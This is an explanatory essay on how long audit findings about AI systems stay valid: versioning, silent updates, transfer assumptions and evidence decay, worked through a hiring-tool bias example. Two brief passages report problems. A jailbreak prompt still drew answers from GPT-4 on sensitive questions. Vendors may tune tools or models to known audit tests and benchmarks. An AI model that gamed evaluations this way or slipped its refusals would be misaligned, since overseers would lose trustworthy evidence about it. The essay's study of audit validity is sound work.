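# How long audit findings about AI systems stay valid

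## AI audits and how systems change after them

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system against criteria fixed in advance, which can come from a law, an industry standard, an ethical principle or a company's own claims about its product. Auditors of hiring software look for unequal treatment of applicants, while those who audit the most capable general-purpose models look for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, and for safeguards that fail.

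Diakopoulos (2026) emphasises in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information that other people have to act on. An employer choosing software or a regulator opening a case usually acts months after the auditor ran the tests, and the system may have changed by then. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an initially accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks."

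### The parts of an audit finding

An audit finding describes how a specified system behaved in a specified test on specified dates. Suppose a software company sells a tool that uses a large language model run by another company to read CVs and recommend which applicants to call for a telephone interview. A supermarket chain uses the tool to fill entry-level jobs. In March, an auditor sends the tool 10,000 pairs of made-up applications. The two applications in each pair match in schooling, work history, age and sex. They differ only in the applicant's name, which is common among White Americans in one and among Black Americans in the other. The tool recommends interviews for 41.0% of the applications with White-sounding names and 39.0% of those with Black-sounding names.

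In most pairs both applications get the same answer, and those pairs carry no information about unequal treatment. In 420 pairs only the White-named applicant gets a yes, and in 220 only the Black-named applicant does. The gap is therefore (420 − 220) / 10,000, or 2.0 percentage points. For *n* pairs, with *b* pairs in which only the first applicant gets a yes and *c* in which only the second does, the standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*, which is 0.25 points here. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.5 points.

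| Part of the finding | In the example |
|---|---|
| System | The CV tool, with the model and settings then in use, at the supermarket chain |
| Dates | 2 to 13 March 2026 |
| Test | 10,000 pairs of applications, identical except for the name |
| Measured quantity | Difference in recommendation rates (a disparity) |
| Result and margin of error | 2.0 points, 95% interval 1.5 to 2.5 |

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of applicants each, built around about 6,000 real US job postings. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, applicants with White-sounding names came out ahead by 2.12 points, with an interval from 1.82 to 2.43. Because each posting appeared in four pairs, the researchers calculated the interval by resampling whole postings instead of treating every pair as independent.

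The margin of error accounts for sampling variation, since another 10,000 pairs built the same way and sent to the same tool in the same fortnight would have given a slightly different gap. It does not account for changes to the tool, and would be just as narrow if the software company had rewritten the tool on 14 March. Small differences between two audits are also weak evidence that a tool has changed, because some tools give inconsistent results from one hour to the next. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

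### What sits behind a model's name

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output. The company selling the CV tool does not have the weights. Its software sends requests to the model on the provider's computers through an interface called an API. Each request contains the CV, the model's name and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's material. Gao and colleagues used a system prompt that told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no."

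The model name in the request may refer to a snapshot or be an alias. A snapshot is a version with a dated or numbered name that the provider intends to keep fixed. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at newer versions. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is, because Anthropic has dropped the dates since its 4.6 generation. For example, claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot.

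Other providers promise less stability. Google writes that its "stable" models "usually don't change," and it moves its "latest" aliases to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new versions under the name chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, so an auditor who records that name without a date has not identified which system was tested.

Even when a model's weights stay fixed, its behaviour can change, because its answers also depend on the serving configuration: hardware, numerical precision, safety filters, the routing of requests, default settings and the system prompt. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model ID but reserves the right to alter the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and says that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Larger differences are possible in principle.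 *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared programs for running openly available models and found a test score of 61.87% under one program, Ollama, against 78.47% under the reference software. The study traced the difference to hidden changes in the prompt or in the way the program picks words. Ollama, for instance, penalises repetition by default, which damages step-by-step reasoning. Because the study compared two programs, it does not show how often commercial providers make changes this large.

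A deployment is a model in use in one setting, with its own interface, instructions, users and data. The supermarket chain's use of the CV tool is one deployment, and the same model may be used in thousands of others.

### Five changes to one hiring tool

Suppose it is now the autumn, and a manager at the supermarket chain takes the March report out of a drawer.

The provider may have made a silent update, a change in what a model name or product returns that users are not told about when it happens. The name in the request stays the same, as do the software company's code, the jobs and the applicants, but the provider could have added a stricter filter, switched to a lower-precision numerical format or, if the name is an alias, substituted new weights. Providers announce many such changes. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, three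 days after releasing them and without renaming either, and advised customers who send images to run their evaluations again. It had also updated GPT-5.5 Instant under its existing name in May. An employer whose tool reads scanned CVs would have had reason to act on the September notice, but would receive no notice of a silent update.

The provider may also replace the audited model with a newly trained successor. The software company can switch to it by changing one line of code, so the weights are entirely new even if the system prompt, the employer and the applicants stay the same. Gao and colleagues tested OpenAI's models across two such replacements, using the same applications and instructions each time. The gap was 2.12 points in favour of White-sounding names in GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.61 points in favour of Black-sounding names in GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, so applying the 2023 finding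 to the later model would have got the direction wrong. In GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

Replacement also makes the old finding hard to check. Once OpenAI shuts a model down, it stops accepting requests through the standard API, so an outside auditor can no longer repeat the March test on the March system. The test may not run on the successor either. Gao and colleagues set the "temperature," which controls randomness in word choice, to zero and switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts neither setting.

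The supermarket chain could also have changed the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on new data. Organisations other than the original developer often do this. In this case, the chain would have used its own records of past applicants and whom it hired. The jobs, the applicants and perhaps the system prompt would stay the same. The fine-tuned model would keep most of what the original learned, and people in the company might still call it by the original's name. But its weights would be new, and the provider's promise to keep a snapshot constant would not cover them. If the chain's managers used to favour some applicants over others, the model may have learned to do the same from the records. Or the extra training may have narrowed the gap, and the March figure does not help determine which happened.

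If a hospital buys the tool because of the supermarket audit, the weights, serving configuration and system prompt can all be identical, but this is still a new deployment with different jobs and applicants. Those differences can change the size of the gap. In the paired test, the whole gap came from the 640 pairs (6.4% of the total) in which the name changed the decision, and these were probably mostly borderline applications. If borderline candidates make up twice the share of the hospital's applicants, and the tool favors the same names among them to the same degree, the gap doubles to 4.0 percentage points. If nearly every applicant is plainly qualified, the gap almost disappears.

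Averages over many jobs can hide differences between groups within each job. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led study of the hiring platform pymetrics. Earlier audits had looked at outcomes in aggregate and detected no significant racial disparities. The Stanford-led team compared groups within each position. It calculated that if the software had passed Asian applicants as often as the group it favoured most, about 29,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. The aggregate result described the individual positions poorly, and it would describe an employer outside the data even less well.

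The fifth change is that applicants start writing differently, while the supermarket chain keeps using the same unmodified tool. When the website Freelancer introduced a tool in April 2023 that drafts cover letters, workers soon used it for 16.8% of all letters, according to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), not counting letters written with chatbots elsewhere. Screening models respond to the difference. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write applications and nine models, not necessarily different ones, assess them. They found that the choice of writing model affected the outcome independently of the candidate's qualifications. In Privacy International's tests, generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones even though they lacked obvious information.

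Suppose AI-written applications to the supermarket chain succeed 10 percentage points more often than others of equal merit, and 60% of one group of applicants use a chatbot, compared with 30% of another. That alone would create a 3-point gap between the groups. The March test would miss this gap because both applications in each pair have the same text. If repeated in the autumn, the test would again give about 2.0 points, correctly showing that the tool treats names as it did before. But this result would mislead a manager who wants to know whether the two groups now fare equally.

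### Who audits, and what they can see

Academics, journalists and campaign groups test AI systems uninvited. Companies hire auditing firms, sometimes because the law requires it. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release, and developers test their own. The usual labels for these groups are confusing. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired auditor "external," whereas *AI auditing* (2024) counts anyone with a contract as "internal."

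AI audits differ more in access than in method. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard terms for access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers background material such as documentation, training data and deployment details.

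Uninvited auditors normally have only black-box access, which Cen and Alur consider the minimum for a meaningful audit. They point out that a black-box test still works after the developer has rebuilt the model, provided the inputs and outputs keep the same form. A university team could therefore repeat its audit by sending the same 10,000 pairs again in the autumn and checking whether the gap had changed, but it could not tell why. Casper and colleagues note that black-box auditors cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of a system, so new weights, a new filter and an edited system prompt may all look alike from outside. Often the team cannot access the employer's tool either. Gao and colleagues queried models through commercial APIs with their own prompt, so their results are evidence about the models and only indirectly about any product an employer has installed.

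Hired auditors see only what their contract allows, and only while it lasts. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the lowest level, a typical audit takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says about itself, and its conclusions "have a short half-life." The second level, where the work takes months, is the first at which auditors verify that the model they examined is the one customers are using.

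Government institutes can test AI systems earlier than anyone else outside the company. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found safety problems that developers then addressed before launch. That is the purpose of such testing, but it also means that the public received a different version from the one in which the institutes found the problems.

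As *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) observes, a developer's own auditors have direct access to systems of which outsiders see only the outputs, and are best placed to learn of an update on the day it happens. But according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. The developer of the model behind the CV tool also has no particular reason to know that a hospital has started using it or that applicants have started using chatbots.

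The manager with the March report has the least access of all, but must decide whether the reported gap of 2.0 points still describes the tool. Which of these changes leave the finding valid, and how could anyone tell?

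## What a finding about one version supports about another

Suppose the manager learns that the software company moved the CV tool to a newer model in July. To go on relying on the March report, the manager has to reason roughly like this:

1. In the March test, the tool recommended applicants with White-sounding names 2.0 points more often than matched applicants with Black-sounding names.
2. Today's tool is the March tool with a newer model from the same provider.
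3. Moving to a newer model from the same provider leaves the gap as it was.
4. So today's tool has a gap of 2.0 points.

The argument for applying a finding about one system to another has three premises: (1) system S showed property F under test M at time *t*; (2) another system, S′, stands in relation R to S; and (3) R preserves F. The conclusion is that S′ has F. R can be "same name, later date," "successor," "fine-tuned copy" or "same tool, different employer." The audit supports premise 1, and a changelog or the supplier's records can support premise 2. Premise 3 is the transfer assumption, that a property measured on one system also holds of another system, or of the same system later. The March audit contains no evidence for it, because the auditor tested only one system.

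The assumption that a finding about one version also holds for another can be false even when the other premises are true. For example, it would have been false for anyone who applied Gao and colleagues' GPT-3.5-turbo result to GPT-4o-mini.

### Why more data from March would not help

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) traces the difficulty to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. But the same evidence fits equally well with the claim that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two claims disagree only about emeralds not examined before that date, so examining more emeralds before then cannot show which claim is true.

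The March data have the same limitation. All 10,000 pairs are consistent with both "the tool favours White-sounding names" and "the tool favours White-sounding names until the model changes in July", and a million pairs from March would be too.

Evidence that the finding extends to another version has to come from elsewhere. Reynolds lists direct samples from the new setting, deliberate changes to features that might matter, background knowledge about which differences are important, and repetition on other systems, sites or periods. For example, the auditor could have run the March test with two different models behind the tool, or looked up what happened to the gap the last few times the provider replaced a model.

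Reynolds also suggests listing five things for each system: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Wherever the two lists differ, the argument needs separate evidence that the difference is harmless. A shared name does not provide that evidence, since "product names and version families don't establish continuity." A shared component does not provide it either. Reynolds cites vendors of legal-research software who advertised their tools as free of invented content because the tools drew on trusted databases. Researchers tested two of these products and found invented content in more than 17% of queries for each.

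Evidence for each of two changes may not cover both together. One team might show that the new model leaves the gap unchanged under the old system prompt, and another that a new prompt leaves it unchanged with the old model. Neither has tested the new model with the new prompt, and the two changes may interact. Reynolds states the general principle as Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁), meaning that good grounds for each of two inferences do not guarantee good grounds for the two in sequence. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) takes the same position on systems that modify themselves, and calls for a fresh assessment whenever later versions inherit, combine or transform earlier changes.

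Testing today's tool directly would avoid the problem until the next change, because the manager would no longer need the March figure to describe the current tool.

### True, repeatable and current

Whether a finding was true, whether someone can repeat it and whether it describes the system now in use are separate questions, and they often have different answers. A different result from a second test therefore does not by itself show that the first was wrong.

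Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran into all three. In September 2025 Facchini asked four language models whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the route used in the audit. Nobody could repeat those three tests in the same way, but that is no reason to doubt the results. Confirming which models had produced them was harder, because Facchini's software had not recorded the model name returned with each answer in 2025. For three models, the providers' billing records matched the study's own counts to within a few per cent. For the fourth, from OpenAI, the only evidence was the code that had sent the requests.

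Often the opposite happens, and a snapshot stays available for years after the supermarket chain has switched to something else. Anyone can still repeat the March test on that snapshot and get nearly the same figure.

Facchini defines the temporal validity of an audit result as the period over which it accurately describes what the audited model name returns. Employers and regulators usually need a wider definition, the period over which the finding remains true of whatever system they are using it to describe. Under this definition, a single finding can have a different period of validity for each system. The 2.0-point gap may still exist in the snapshot, have disappeared from the supermarket's tool, and never have existed in the hospital's.

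### The same problem in social science

Social scientists were debating this before language models were widely used. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) starts from external validity, or whether a result from one place and population holds in another. Munger treats temporal validity as external validity when the other setting is in the future, as it always is for anyone who wants to act on a result.

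A standard statistical method for applying an experimental result to a new setting is to estimate the effect for each kind of person in the old setting, then average those effects over the mix of people in the new one. This works only if every kind of person in the new setting also appeared in the old one, and Munger objects that new kinds keep appearing over time. No study of state censorship from before the mid-2000s had data on citizens with smartphones, so no reweighting could have shown how censorship would work once protesters had them. Similarly, a hiring audit from 2021 contains no cover letters drafted with ChatGPT.

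Munger distinguishes changes in the effect from changes in the composition of the population. For the CV tool, the effect is how the tool treats a given application, and the composition is the mix of applications it receives. If only the mix changes and no new kind of application appears, an auditor can partly correct the old figure by reweighting it. If the tool starts treating applications differently, the auditor has to test again.

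Past stability is a poor guide to when that will happen. Munger uses Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that gets food from the farmer every day and expects more on Christmas Day, when the farmer kills it. Munger concludes that anyone who applies an old result, however much past data they have, must at some point judge that the new setting is similar enough. In an audit, that judgement is the transfer assumption.

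Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, think this is too pessimistic. They are replying to a later, 2023 version of Munger's argument, which says that external validity requires knowledge of the target, that the target is in the future, and that we cannot have knowledge of the future. They accept that this would be troubling if research were worth doing only when an estimate was guaranteed to hold in the target setting. But a rule such as "if you meet a disease, look for a microorganism" is often wrong and still very useful. They also point out that much social change is adaptation, which researchers can study. When health authorities published death rates from surgery, sicker patients are thought to have fared worse, partly because hospitals could improve their figures by treating healthier ones. AI companies likewise adjust their models to do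 well on well-known benchmarks.

This reply helps auditors who know why a system behaves the way it does. Auditors with black-box access often don't know, and even a known mechanism rarely reveals how large the effect will be in the next version. If the software company knows that auditors will send pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, it can also adapt by training the tool to handle such pairs, and a good result is then weaker evidence about how the tool treats real applicants.

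### Which claims outlast the version

A finding's age is not enough to determine whether it is out of date. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) distinguishes model age, the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it, from claim currency, the extent to which the study's conclusion is still adequately supported after later changes. Iacono examined 40 empirical papers and reports published between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days at publication. In 35 of them, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor. Only seven identified the tested version precisely, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

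Iacono chose the 40 for variety, not at random, and coded them alone, so the figures are not estimates for the field. The release of a successor also does not make an older result wrong. Iacono measures distance from the current model in days, but notes that the number and scale of releases since the test, and changes to the surrounding system, such as search tools or routing, may matter more. Two models of the same age can therefore differ from the current one by very different amounts.

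How a version change affects a conclusion depends on the kind of conclusion. Iacono expects rankings, statements of what AI can or cannot do, and claims about deployed behaviour such as refusals or cost to become outdated fastest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, although the test set-ups differed. Error patterns may persist while scores change, and findings about people and institutions, such as how far students trust a chatbot, often last longer. These distinctions are Iacono's untested proposal. Iacono suggests writing "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C" instead of "LLMs achieve Z."

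Audits also produce kinds of claim that Iacono's list omits, including claims about past harm and reports that the auditor found nothing wrong. It helps to compare them by imagining that the developer replies to each, "That version is no longer in use."

| Claim | Example | Force of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Past harm | The tool rejected an applicant in March who would have got an interview under another name | None: the rejection still happened |
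| Current rate | The tool favours White-sounding names by 2.0 points | Strong, if true, but today's rate is then unknown |
| Ranking | This tool has the smallest gap of ten on the market | Strong, and a change to any of the other nine would do the same damage |
| Mechanism | The tool marks people down for breaks in employment | Weak, unless the new version does this differently |
| Possibility | CV tools that use language models can treat names unequally | None: one real case is enough |
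| No violation found | 3,000 attempts to extract another applicant's data all failed | Strong, and the developer loses its own evidence |

A claim of past harm needs its own evidence. The paired test used made-up people, so it cannot show that the tool rejected any particular person. The Stanford-led study of pymetrics examined real applications and decisions already made, so later versions of the software cannot change its count.

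The reply that the model has been replaced defeats the claim that the tool favours White-sounding names by 2.0 points today, but it provides no evidence that the gap has closed. Someone should also check that the old model is no longer in use, because providers often keep one running beside its replacement. In October 2026, three months after releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI still served the gpt-4.1 snapshot that Facchini had audited in 2025.

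Rankings go out of date more easily than single rates because they depend on several systems. If each of ten tools has a 10% chance of a material change in a given month, and the changes are independent, the chance that none changes materially that month is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

A claim about a mechanism stays valid as long as the cause is still present. Ollama's default repetition penalty harms step-by-step reasoning, and it may harm a new model's reasoning too if someone runs the model with the same default. The loss could be larger or smaller, so an auditor would need a new test to measure it.

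Claims about what systems of a certain kind can do raise a different difficulty, because one case shows that a failure is possible but not how widely it occurs. Facchini offers a theory of "evidence anchoring" for this. A property can belong to one model or to a whole class of models, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Either the organisation that has to answer for the system controls changes to it, or someone else does. Facchini is mainly concerned with biases of a whole class in models that a provider controls, and makes four propositions about them:

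- The bias persists when the provider changes the model.
- Evidence about one particular model expires anyway.
- Neither the organisation nor the regulator can see from the evidence or the model's answers when this happens.
- The organisation therefore ends up explaining a model it does not control, with evidence about a model that may be gone.

In Facchini's data, the size of the bias changed but its direction stayed the same. Founders from elite universities received more investment in all 16 runs, which covered models from five providers. But Facchini chose this bias as a test case partly because it was large and present in every model. Facchini also settled on the current form of the theory after collecting data from the first two of three rounds. It would be risky to assume that a 2-point gap between names would also keep its direction, especially since Gao and colleagues found a reversal.

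### Failures found and failures not found

The difference between the last two rows of the table matters for safety assessments. One recorded failure proves that the failure was possible, but a clean result has to cover everything the auditor did not try. Srivastava and Sah (2026) write in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that the evidence needed before a system may operate is typically "negative-existential," meaning that it has to show that no failures occur within a stated range of conditions.

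Even for the version tested, a clean record only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each attempt has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the probability of *n* clean attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.1%, or about 200 failures in 200,000 similar requests. The limit applies only to requests like those the auditor sent, and an attacker will look for other kinds.

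After an update, the auditor who found a failure can check for it again within minutes by resending the input that caused it, while the auditor who found nothing must repeat all 3,000 attempts to reach the same limit. But if the old input no longer causes the failure, the developer may have removed the underlying fault or only blocked that one input, and the auditor has to try variations to find out which.

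Adverse findings are more durable than clean ones only in some respects. An average gap of 2.0 points is a rate, and inferring from it that the new version is biased requires the same transfer assumption as inferring from an average gap of zero that the new version is safe. Clean results also remain useful, because an employer can cite one to defend decisions it made with the tested version.

Relying on an out-of-date adverse finding may reduce a developer's sales, while relying on an out-of-date clean result may leave a dangerous system running. Srivastava and Sah set a high default standard for permission to operate, because deploying an unsafe system can do more harm than any benefit it might have brought. To be consistent, a developer that dismisses criticism of an earlier version because the system has changed should also stop advertising that version's clean report.

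### Decay rates for evidence

Srivastava and Sah propose that organisations renew their evidence based on how fast it ages rather than on a fixed schedule. They model the confidence that evidence gives a decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, as roughly *C*₀ · e^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀)), where *C*₀ is the confidence at the time of the audit, *t*₀, and λ is a decay rate specific to the domain. The organisation sets a threshold τ in advance and renews the evidence when confidence falls to τ, which takes ln(*C*₀/τ)/λ. If confidence starts at 0.95 and the threshold is 0.80, the evidence needs renewal after about 17 months when λ is 0.01 per month, and after about three and a half months when λ is 0.05.

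But software does not wear out gradually. The CV tool may have behaved one way until the July update and another way afterward. Srivastava and Sah concede in a footnote that their curve is illustrative and that real decay is often discontinuous. The curve also falls to zero, although they say elsewhere that confidence should fall only to what it would be without any evidence.

An average rate can still help someone who oversees many systems. Suppose each tool changes materially at random times, once every eight months on average. The chance that a given tool has not changed after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/8), which is 69% after three months, 47% after six and 22% after twelve. Although each tool changes abruptly, this curve gives the expected share of the group that is still unchanged. A regulator that oversees 100 tools and gets no notice of updates could expect about 31 to have changed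 within three months and plan its re-audits accordingly.

The plan would need some slack because the changes are not independent. If 60 of the tools use the same model, one update can alter all 60 on the same day. The average is also of little use to the supermarket manager, who has only one tool and would learn more from a changelog entry.

The data for estimating λ are also scarce. Iacono found three clear repeats in 40 studies and declines to estimate a general rate. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) by their main concern. Only 14 dealt mainly with validity over time, the fewest of any category. A single rate for each domain may also be too coarse, since a ranking of hiring tools and a record of past harm belong to the same domain but stay valid for quite different lengths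 of time.

Facchini is stricter and would not count a result as evidence about the system after the day it was collected until researchers understand how the provider's changes affect what the audit measured. Taken literally, this standard would have made the March report useless to the manager on 14 March. It seems more practical to ask how large a change would make the conclusion false.

### How much change a pass can absorb

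Suppose another audit looks at real applicants and finds that the tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The tool passes the rule of thumb used by US employment regulators, who generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact.

Then the company updates the tool. Judging by earlier updates, each rate may move by up to 3 percentage points. If the men's rate rises to 53% and the women's falls to 39%, the ratio is 0.74. If they move towards each other, to 47% and 45%, it is 0.96. The updated tool's ratio could be anywhere between these, so it may no longer pass, although 0.84 is still the correct figure for the version the auditor tested. An update could also turn a fail into a pass. Rates of 50% and 35% give a ratio of 0.70, but if each moves 3 points towards the other, the ratio becomes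 0.81.

Whether the tool still passes depends largely on whether the two rates move together. If both rise by 3 points the ratio is 0.85, and if both fall by 3 points it is 0.83. A small change threatens the pass only when the rates move apart. For a higher rate *p*₁ and a lower rate *p*₂, the largest movement in each that still guarantees a pass is (*p*₂ − 0.8*p*₁)/1.8. That is 1.1 points for this tool, and it would be 4.4 points for a tool that selected 50% of men and 48% of women.

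The figure of 3 points cannot come from the audit, because the audit's margin of error covers only sampling variation. In an example from political science, *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* found that real variation in effects over time tended to be larger than the statistical uncertainty researchers had reported. For an AI tool, the best source for the figure is a series of re-audits after earlier updates. Changes can also add up over several updates. After two updates that each move the rates by up to 3 points, the rates could be 56% and 36%, and the ratio 0.64.

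An auditor could print the tolerance beside the ratio: "0.84, a pass as long as neither rate has moved by more than 1.1 points." Later readers would then know how small a change to look for.

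## Changes behind an unchanged model name

Suppose instead that the software company never switched models in July. The manager asks which model the CV tool uses and gets the same dated name that appears in the March report. That rules out an openly announced successor, but the provider controls what runs under that name and can change it without changing the name.

Facchini divides changes behind an unchanged model name into version drift and product drift. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider delivers it differently, for instance with new default settings. In product drift, the provider removes the model or replaces it with another under the same name. The distinction helps a customer read a changelog, but a black-box auditor usually cannot tell the two apart.

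### When is it still the same system?

On 1 July 2026 Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service after almost three weeks offline, with unchanged weights and a new safety filter. Whether an earlier audit finding still holds depends on what the audit measured. The filter may have changed how often the model helps to write attack code, so a finding about that rate may be out of date. A finding about how the model treats names on supermarket job applications probably still holds. It might not hold for applications to a research laboratory, if virology terms in the CVs trigger the filter.

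Google's change of 8 October 2026 looks easier to classify because it substituted a different model. From that day, requests for gemini-3.7-flash went to gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini had audited the older model 24 days earlier. Google recorded the redirect in its changelog, but nothing in the model's answers showed it, so a customer who never read the changelog would have kept citing an audit of a model that no longer handled their requests.

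The software company can also change the CV tool while the provider changes nothing. For example, it might add a line to the system prompt telling the tool to prefer applicants with unbroken employment. The model's name and weights would stay the same, and no provider's changelog would mention the edit, but the gap between the two groups of names could widen or close.

Some products use a router, a program that picks which of several models answers each request. Suppose a router sends two-thirds of CVs to a model with a gap of 3.0 points and the rest to a model with no gap. The March audit would then find a gap of 2.0 points, the weighted average of the two. If the provider later reverses the proportions to save money, the gap falls to 1.0 point, although neither model has changed.

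Providers can also run a model at lower numerical precision, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. This changes the weights, but a provider could reasonably call it the same model. Rounding is most likely to flip close decisions, and in the March test the whole gap came from the 6.4% of pairs in which the name tipped the decision. Rounding could therefore change a disparity even if its effect is too small to show up in a general accuracy score.

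Comparing names or weights doesn't always show whether two systems are the same. Google's redirect kept the name and changed the weights, while the Fable 5 filter left the weights alone and may have changed the behaviour. It makes more sense to ask whether any difference between the two systems changes the measured quantity enough to alter the audit's conclusion. By that standard, a system can count as the same for a bias finding but different for a safety finding after a single update. Applying the standard requires evidence of how much behaviour changes, which researchers began collecting for commercial language models in 2023.

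### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June snapshots of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same questions. They used the default system prompt and a low temperature of 0.1. Each snapshot had its own dated name, but a customer who used only the general name could have encountered the difference between snapshots without changing any code.

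| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (correct) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, a digit puzzle (correct) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (answered) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak prompt (answered) | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
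| Programming problems (code runs and passes as delivered) | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The two models often moved in opposite directions. GPT-4 also gave opinions less often, answering 97.6% of survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. Its score on a US medical licensing exam fell only slightly, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so a hospital that checked only the average score would have missed most of the changes. As many as 8% of answers could have gone from right to wrong while 4% went from wrong to right.

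Some of that change is noise, which Chen and colleagues measured on the opinion survey by running each snapshot of GPT-3.5 twice. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. Between March and June, 27% of answers differed.

Many people took the prime-number result to mean that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that this confused capability with behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in its first round of training, which is very expensive and which developers do not repeat. Developers often redo the cheaper fine-tuning that follows, and this changes how the model responds to a given prompt, so a model can stop doing something it is still able to do.

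In the programming test, the June version of GPT-4 had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running. With the marks removed, more of its programs worked than the March version's.

The prime-number result is more complicated because Chen and colleagues first tested only primes, 500 of them. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite." They argued that neither version was actually checking for factors. Chen and colleagues' revised study adds 500 composites, and the March version still scores 84% on the revised test.

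The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently identify composites with small factors. The June version classified nearly 99% of the numbers as composite, usually without showing any working, and scored about 51% because half of the numbers were composite.

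Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study did not show a loss of capability. Zou, who co-wrote it, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether such models are improving or declining. But a change in behaviour can make an old audit finding out of date even if capability is unchanged. A bias audit measures behaviour because applicants are affected by what the tool does, not by what it could do under another prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that changed behaviour can break products built on a model.

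GPT-4 answered far fewer sensitive questions in June, but the jailbreak prompt still got direct answers to 31% of the questions. In a safety assessment, a developer could truthfully report that refusals had improved, while an older finding that the model was able to produce such answers remained correct.

### One snapshot, a year apart

The 2023 comparison was between two snapshots that OpenAI presented as different versions. Facchini's Study 1 tests whether a single snapshot still behaves the same after a year.

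In each request, Facchini told the model that it was an experienced venture capitalist, gave the same pitch for a start-up with an AI language-learning tool, and stated the founder's name, pronouns and university. The model had to say whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros. The 216 founder profiles covered two genders, six origin groups, three names for each combination of gender and origin, and six universities. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini sent each profile 25 times, making 5,400 requests per run.

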